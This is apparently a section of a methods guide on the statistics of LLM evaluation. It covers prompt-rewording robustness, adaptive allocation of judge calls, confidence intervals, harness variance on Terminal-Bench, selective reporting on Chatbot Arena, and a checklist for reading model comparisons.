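*The LALA Benchmark* (Foster, McGillivray and colleagues, 2026) applies the ReliableEval approach to written analysis. Linguists, philosophers and literary scholars wrote 236 questions with reference answers. The questions include why two people laugh at a pun and how Hamlet's soliloquy changes when someone rewrites it in the style of a chatbot.

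A language model produced up to ten versions of 222 of the questions. Seventeen models answered all 2,131 versions, giving 36,227 responses. GPT-5.6 Sol and the much smaller Qwen3 14B scored each response from 0 to 2 against the expert's answer. The researchers averaged the scores over the versions of each question and then over questions, so every question counted equally regardless of how many versions it had.

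Human experts had separately scored the models' answers to the original questions. Their ranking and Sol's agreed on 132 of the 136 pairs of models, and no model moved more than two places. This is good evidence that the overall order holds after rewording, especially as the judge changed too. It is weaker evidence for the order of close pairs. The experts scored Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview above GPT-5.6 Sol, by 64.4 to 59.9 per cent, while Sol scored itself higher, by 56.0 to 52.9. The cause could be the rewording, the new answers or a preference by Sol for its own answers.

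Switching the judge between Sol and Qwen had a larger effect than changing the wording and replacing human judges with Sol at the same time. On the same responses, Sol ranked GPT-OSS 120B eleventh and Qwen ranked it second. Testing more rewordings would not have revealed this disagreement between judges.

Some rewordings also changed the question. One replaced "Miltonic sonnet", which is a specific form, with a sonnet "inspired by Milton". Another prompt tested whether models would notice the word "genome", which the experts had planted in a passage by Kant. Its rewording added a question about Kant's concept of natural purpose, which drew attention away from the planted word. Both rewordings passed the automatic checks. Averaging over ten versions reduces the influence of one bad rewrite but doesn't remove it.

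Missing answers also affected the comparison. Ministral Reasoning produced no readable answer in 35.5 per cent of cases. Under Sol's scoring, it got 19.3 per cent, against 27.9 for the Instruct version of the same model. After the researchers excluded the failed responses, Reasoning led by 29.8 to 28.3 on the remaining 199 questions.

### Spending judge calls where scores vary

The remaining method saves calls when scoring texts that have already been generated. An LLM judge may give one summary the same score every time and another anything from 2 to 5, so scoring both the same number of times wastes calls on the first. The selective aggregation of judge prompts discussed earlier uses a similar idea, but it varies the wording of the judge's prompt.

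Saha, Wagde and Kveton (2026), in *LLM-as-Judge on a Budget*, always send the next call to the text with the largest value of $\sigma_i^2/n_i$, where $\sigma_i^2$ is the variance of the judge's scores for text *i* and $n_i$ the number of calls so far. With a total budget of *B* calls, text *i* ends up with about

$$n_i \approx B\,\frac{\sigma_i^2}{\sum_j \sigma_j^2}$$

Nobody knows the variances in advance, so the algorithm first scores every text the same number of times to estimate them. It then raises each estimate by a percentage in case it is too low. If a text's first scores are all identical, its estimated variance is zero even after this increase, so it receives no more calls.

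A simulation compared the adaptive method with equal allocation on 1,000 responses from the HelpSteer2 dataset. Two small judge models had scored each response 30 times on helpfulness, correctness, complexity and verbosity, and the simulation drew from those scores. At 50,000 calls, the adaptive method had a smaller worst error than equal allocation for both judges on all four qualities. For GPT-4.1 nano's helpfulness ratings, the worst error was 0.27 points with the adaptive method and 0.41 with equal allocation.

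Saha and colleagues say the adaptive method reaches the same error as equal allocation with about half the calls. Their table only partly supports this. With 50,000 calls, the adaptive method beat equal allocation with 100,000 in four of the eight cases and did worse in the other four.

The warm-up took 20,164 calls, or about 20 per text, so a study that scores each text two or three times would end before the warm-up did. Setting the algorithm's error parameter too loosely shortened the warm-up, but the error stopped falling, and by 50,000 calls the method was no better than equal allocation.

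The method is also designed to keep the largest error on any single text small, which is useful for picking out individual responses but is not the goal when comparing models. For estimating a model's average score, the best allocation gives each text calls in proportion to the standard deviation of its scores, not the variance. A text with three times the standard deviation should get three times as many calls rather than nine. Even then the gain is usually small, because judge noise averages out over the texts. With 1,000 texts, one call each and a standard deviation of half a point, the noise adds less than 0.02 points to the standard error.

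The most serious weakness is bias. The calculation assumes that a judge's scores average out to the true score, so a judge that always makes the same error looks perfectly reliable. In JudgeSense, for example, Llama 3 8B's coherence ratings were perfectly repeatable but depended on the wording of the judge prompt. The adaptive method would give texts rated this way no calls after the warm-up. One remedy is to draw a judge prompt at random for every call, so that the variance includes disagreement between prompts.

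*Instance-Optimal Estimation with Multiple LLM Judges on a Budget* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to several judges with different prices. Its best allocation sends each text to the judge with the lowest product of price and variance. This is efficient if all judges apply the same standard, which the researchers acknowledge is an idealisation. If they don't, the allocation can bias a comparison of models. For example, if most of model A's texts go to a lenient judge and most of model B's to a strict one, A will lead for that reason alone.

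Money may then be better spent on human ratings to correct the judge than on more judge calls. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) gives a rule for dividing the budget so that another dollar spent on either would reduce the variance by the same amount.

Adaptive methods that choose which prompts to run can also leave many prompts untested when the budget is small. *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (2025) reports that its method had tried only 26 per cent of the prompts in JailbreakBench, a safety test, after as many generations as there were prompts. Its estimates for the rest came entirely from assumptions made before testing. After four times as many generations, it had tried every prompt.

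### Checking the order under each wording

Two models can have the same average, median and worst score over a set of wordings and still score differently under every one. If A scores 70 and 60 under two wordings while B scores 60 and 70, their distributions are identical, but each model leads by ten points under one wording. PromptEval's percentiles and ReliableEval's box plots would show no difference between them.

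A model can lead clearly on average and still trail under some prompt wordings. Suppose model A leads by three points on average, and its lead has a standard deviation of 3.8 points across wordings, as in the worked example with three models. If the lead is roughly normally distributed, A trails under about one wording in five. More calls make the estimate of the average lead more precise but don't change that share.

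Polo and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini score four models of similar ability using 100 different judge prompts. The ranking of the models changed under 36 per cent of the prompts. Some prompts also produced higher scores for all four models, which by itself would not change the ranking.

A team that wants to claim that model A consistently beats model B can draw a dozen prompt wordings at random and run both models on the same items under each, with enough items to distinguish a real lead from noise. If A leads under all twelve, the team can be 95 per cent confident that A trails under no more than about 22 per cent of similar wordings. If A leads under all of 30 wordings, the limit is about 10 per cent. PromptEval's predictions can't replace these runs, because they may make similar wordings look more alike than they are.

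## Reporting the result and judging other people's comparisons

A crossed study produces a grid of scores, but most readers will see only one or two numbers from it. How the team summarises the grid can change which model appears to win. How far to trust the result depends on what the team varied and what it left out of the report.

### Choosing a summary score

Mizrahi and colleagues propose three scores for three kinds of user. If $s_i$ is a model's score under wording *i*, on a scale from 0 to 1, and there are *V* wordings, then

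$$\mathrm{Max} = \max_i s_i \qquad \mathrm{Avg} = \frac{1}{V}\sum_i s_i \qquad \mathrm{Combined} = \mathrm{Max}\times\left[1-(\mathrm{Max}-\mathrm{Avg})\right]$$

The maximum suits a team building one application, the average suits a developer presenting a new model, and the combined score suits someone choosing a model for a platform that handles many tasks, such as a general chatbot. The part in square brackets is 1 if the model does equally well under every wording, and it falls as the gap between the best and average scores grows.

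On the rhyming-word task, Falcon-Instruct-7B scores 0.74 with its best wording and 0.17 on average, which gives it a combined score of 0.32. Vicuna-13B scores 0.74 and 0.15, for a combined score of 0.30. A hypothetical model that scored 0.50 under every wording would have a combined score of 0.50. A company that can pick its template would do better with Falcon or Vicuna, while anyone whose users write their own prompts would do better with the hypothetical model.

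If the average stays the same, a higher maximum lowers the combined score once the maximum exceeds (1 + Avg)/2, which is 0.585 for Falcon-Instruct. If that model's best wording scored 0.585 instead of 0.74 and its average did not change, its combined score would rise from 0.32 to 0.34. For a chatbot, the average and a low percentile are easier to interpret, since users are unlikely to find the best wording.

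The maximum also depends on how many wordings a team tried, so a best score from 200 wordings is not comparable with a best score from 10.

### What each design can support

For each design, the table gives the strongest claim that the design can support and a sentence about its limits that the team can adapt for its report.

| Design | Example of a claim | Limitation to state |
|---|---|---|
| One model, one wording | This model scored 67 with this template | "Other models and other wordings may give different scores." |
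| Several models, one wording | A scored higher than B with this template | "Rewording the template could change the gap between the models or reverse it." |
| One model, several wordings | This model scored between 60 and 72 under these wordings | "Other models may respond differently to the same rewordings." |
| Several models and several wordings, fully crossed | A scored higher than B on average under wordings of this kind | "The result applies to these models, this kind of wording and item, and this scoring method." |

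The same limits apply to comparisons between conditions. A study that tests one persona text in five models belongs in the second row, and one that tests five persona texts in one model belongs in the third.

The limitation should appear wherever the claim does. If an abstract states that A summarises better than B and only an appendix mentions that the comparison used a single template, most readers will believe the broader claim. Adding "with the template we tested" to the abstract solves the problem.

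Testing every model with every wording doesn't guarantee a clear answer. For the worked example of three models and four wordings, an accurate report would read: "C ranked last under all four wordings. A averaged one point more than B (95 per cent interval −6 to 8), but each scored higher than the other under two wordings, so we cannot say which is better."

### What an interval should cover

A confidence interval describes how much a result might change if someone repeated the study, so its width depends on which parts of the study would change in the repeat. The NIST report *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) calls accuracy on a benchmark's own questions *benchmark accuracy* and accuracy on all similar questions *generalized accuracy*.

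Suppose a team runs *N* questions *R* times each. As before, $\mu_w$ is the average variance between runs on the same question, and $\sigma_b^2$ is the variance between questions in the model's chance of success. The average score then has these variances:

$$\text{benchmark accuracy: } \frac{\mu_w}{NR} \qquad\qquad \text{generalized accuracy: } \frac{\sigma_b^2}{N} + \frac{\mu_w}{NR}$$

For example, suppose a model averages 70 per cent on 200 questions with five runs each, with $\mu_w$ at 0.042 and $\sigma_b^2$ at 0.168. The 95 per cent interval extends 1.3 points either side of the average for benchmark accuracy and 5.8 points for generalized accuracy. Ten runs per question would narrow the benchmark figure to 0.9 points and leave the generalized one almost unchanged.

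The simplest way to calculate the standard error is to divide the standard deviation of the question scores by the square root of the number of questions. According to NIST, the resulting interval is valid for generalized accuracy but too wide for benchmark accuracy. In tests of 22 language models, mixed models gave narrower intervals for generalized accuracy, but they require extra assumptions about the data.

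Two tasks with the same average score can also have different sources of uncertainty. The tested models averaged about 83 per cent on each of two BIG-bench Hard tasks, one about reading tables and one about spotting invalid arguments. On the table task, their answers to a given question varied less between runs than on the argument task, but their accuracy varied more between questions. Repeating runs would therefore reduce uncertainty less on the table task, and adding questions would reduce it more.

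Both kinds of accuracy are about the questions, so neither interval accounts for changes in the template's wording. To support a claim that model A beats model B under other wordings, the error estimate also needs to include the variance from the interaction between model and wording, divided by the number of wordings tested.

Leaving out that kind of variance does more harm as a study grows. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing simulated this with data from Chatbot Arena, a public site where users vote for the better of two anonymous responses. Three LLM judges, each with five judge prompts, replaced the voters. Intervals based on one judge and one prompt were supposed to contain the average over all 15 combinations 95 per cent of the time. They did reasonably well with 100 matches, but with 2,000 they contained it only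 78 per cent of the time, because the extra matches narrowed each interval around the answer that its one judge and prompt would give.

Readers need to know what an interval covers, and practice varies widely. Messing notes that the coding benchmark SWE-bench reports scores without any interval, while MLE-bench and PaperBench, two tests of AI agents on research tasks, report only the error across repeated runs. The intervals in OpenAI's system cards are computed by resampling attempts at the same problems, which OpenAI acknowledges "can lead to overly tight confidence intervals". Messing advises treating an interval based only on reruns as a lower limit on the uncertainty.

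### Neighbouring models on Terminal-Bench

In Messing's reanalysis of Terminal-Bench 2.0, described earlier, the published intervals separated 4 of the 16 neighbouring pairs of models, while intervals that also covered variation between tasks and harnesses separated none.

Checking whether two confidence intervals overlap is a strict test of whether two scores differ. If the scores are independent and have the same standard error, they must differ by 3.9 standard errors before their 95 per cent intervals separate, but by only 2.8 for the difference to be statistically significant. When both models attempt the same tasks, the required gap is usually smaller still, because the tasks' shared difficulty cancels when one score is subtracted from the other.

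A LessWrong post, *terminal bench leaderboard rankings luck or skill*, avoids this problem by testing each difference directly. Its author resampled whole tasks and corrected for the number of comparisons. Of the 25 neighbouring pairs among 26 agents, 24 did not differ significantly. The analysis did not add any variation between harnesses, so uncertainty about the tasks alone was enough to make most neighbours indistinguishable. The leaderboard is much better at separating agents that are far apart, since only 23 per cent of all 325 pairs were indistinguishable.

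Messing counts harnesses as prompt variants because a harness sets the system prompt, the tools and the loop in which the agent acts and sees the result. Of these, only the system prompt is wording. Different tools or a different loop can change how a model works on a task, so harnesses may not meet Messing's rule for valid variants.

Benchmark results suggest that harnesses differ in more than their instructions. In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Linderman and Re kept the OpenAI model the same and replaced the Codex harness with one called Terminus 2. Accuracy fell by up to 29.9 points, but a larger budget for each task closed the gap. They conclude that the limit was time rather than the model's ability, and time has little to do with how the instructions were worded.

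Messing estimated the interaction between model and harness from runs with matching settings, which should remove some of these differences but not the difference in tools. The reanalysis is therefore good evidence against a claim that, whatever the harness, one model is a better agent than the model ranked next to it. It provides little evidence about how much rewording alone would change the ranking. If a company has already chosen its harness, the interval should include variation between tasks but not variation between harnesses.

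Terminal-Bench 4.0 now allows eight hours for every task, and the strongest models rarely run out of time, so gaps caused by slow harnesses should be smaller. Its maintainers also require new runs whenever they change a task's prompt, tools or resources.

That rule matters when a paper copies older models' scores from a leaderboard. Buchanan and colleagues found defects in 28 of the 89 tasks in version 2.0. Fixing them raised scores by up to 12 points but barely changed the ranking of 19 agents (the correlation between the old and new rankings was 0.958). A new model scored on the corrected tasks would therefore have an unfair advantage over an old model scored on the original ones.

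### Publishing only the best result

Chatbot Arena allowed some companies to test several versions of a model in private and publish only the score they preferred. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that Meta tested 27 private versions before it released Llama 4. The highest of 27 scores will tend to be too high even if all the versions are equally good, as will the best score from several prompt wordings.

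To test this on the real site, the researchers submitted two identical copies of the model Aya-Vision-8B. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points, so the 17-point gap is ordinary noise, but a company could have published only the higher score.

Singh and colleagues also simulated the gain from private testing, but the paper's figures conflict. Its summary gives about 100 points for 10 versions, while the main text gives about 50 points for 20 versions. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard.

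Messing calculates the expected gain from choosing the best of *K* equally good versions as

$$\mathrm{E}\left[\max(Z_1,\ldots,Z_K)\right]\times\sigma$$

where each *Z* is a random draw from a standard normal distribution and σ is the standard deviation of the noise in a score. For 27 versions, the first factor is about 2.0, so the best score is typically two standard deviations too high. Ten versions already give about three quarters of that gain.

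The table shows Messing's estimates for 27 versions in Elo points, the rating scale that the Arena uses. A lead of 56 points corresponds to winning about 58 per cent of matches. The first column of results comes from 4,676 matches, with a median of 163 per model. The second column is a projection to 3,464 votes per model, the median number a model has when it joins the live leaderboard.

| Who chooses the better response | Gain with 4,676 matches in all | Projected gain with 3,464 votes per model |
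|---|---|---|
| Human voters | 45 | 10 |
| One LLM judge with one prompt | 56 | 41 |
| Three LLM judges with five prompts each, averaged | 32 | 7 |

More votes remove most of the gain from lucky matches, but they don't remove the noise from relying on one judge and one prompt. Averaging over both judges and prompts reduces the gain at either dataset size. In the smaller dataset, averaging over only the judges or only the prompts lowered the gain from 56 to 46 points.

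People vote on the Arena, and a new model usually receives far more than 163 votes. The projected gain under those conditions is 10 points, so the 56-point figure is not an estimate of what Meta gained. Real differences between Meta's versions could have made the gain larger, but choosing a better version is legitimate if the company then releases it. The larger gains with a single judge require changing the judge or its prompt between attempts, which a team can do when it runs its own tests.

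Researchers have the same freedom when they choose models and prompts for a study. Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, measured how much these choices can distort conclusions when language models label texts for social science. They repeated 37 labelling tasks with 18 models and at least five prompts per task, then used the labels to test 2,361 hypotheses. One hypothesis was that Conservative manifestos in Britain contain more right-wing economic statements than Labour ones. They treated the conclusion from human labels as correct.

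A researcher who chose the model and prompt after seeing the results could find a significant effect for 94.4 per cent of the hypotheses where the human labels showed none. Limiting the choice to the seven best models lowered this figure to 69.7 per cent. The researcher could also reverse 68 per cent of the effects that the human labels did show.

The high figures partly reflect how many combinations were available. Ninety independent tests at the 5 per cent level would produce at least one false positive 99 per cent of the time. It is more worrying that even researchers who chose a single prompt and one of the seven best models in good faith would face an average false-positive rate of between 26 and 30 per cent, depending on the model.

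These percentages come from labelling with models that are now old, so they don't carry over to comparisons of generated text. But a team comparing generated text can still choose which prompts to report. In the worked grid, for example, a team could make either A or B the winner by publishing only P1 or only P3.

Baumann and colleagues recommend choosing the models, prompts and settings in advance and reporting the results for every combination. They also found that manipulation is harder when a result has to appear under more than one prompt or in more than one model. A plan for comparing generated text should also name the judges and judge prompts. Singh and colleagues similarly propose that leaderboards keep every submitted score public.

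### A checklist for reading a comparison

- Did the researchers publish the exact templates, including the judge prompt? Without them, nobody can check that the wordings set the same task or repeat the test. Mizrahi and colleagues point out that the reports introducing GPT-4, Gemini, PaLM and LLaMA did not disclose the templates used for evaluation.
- Who tuned the templates, and on which model? A lead is more convincing if every model received the same amount of tuning and the final scores come from new items.
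- Does the paper show the difference between the models under each wording? Separate averages or ranges for each model can hide reversals.
- Did the researchers repeat any runs, and how did they count them? One run per item is usually enough with hundreds of items. For a claim about other items, many runs of a few items still count as only a few.
- Did they vary the judge and its prompt on the same texts? If not, a small lead may reflect one judge's preferences. The risk is greater when the judge is also one of the models in the comparison.
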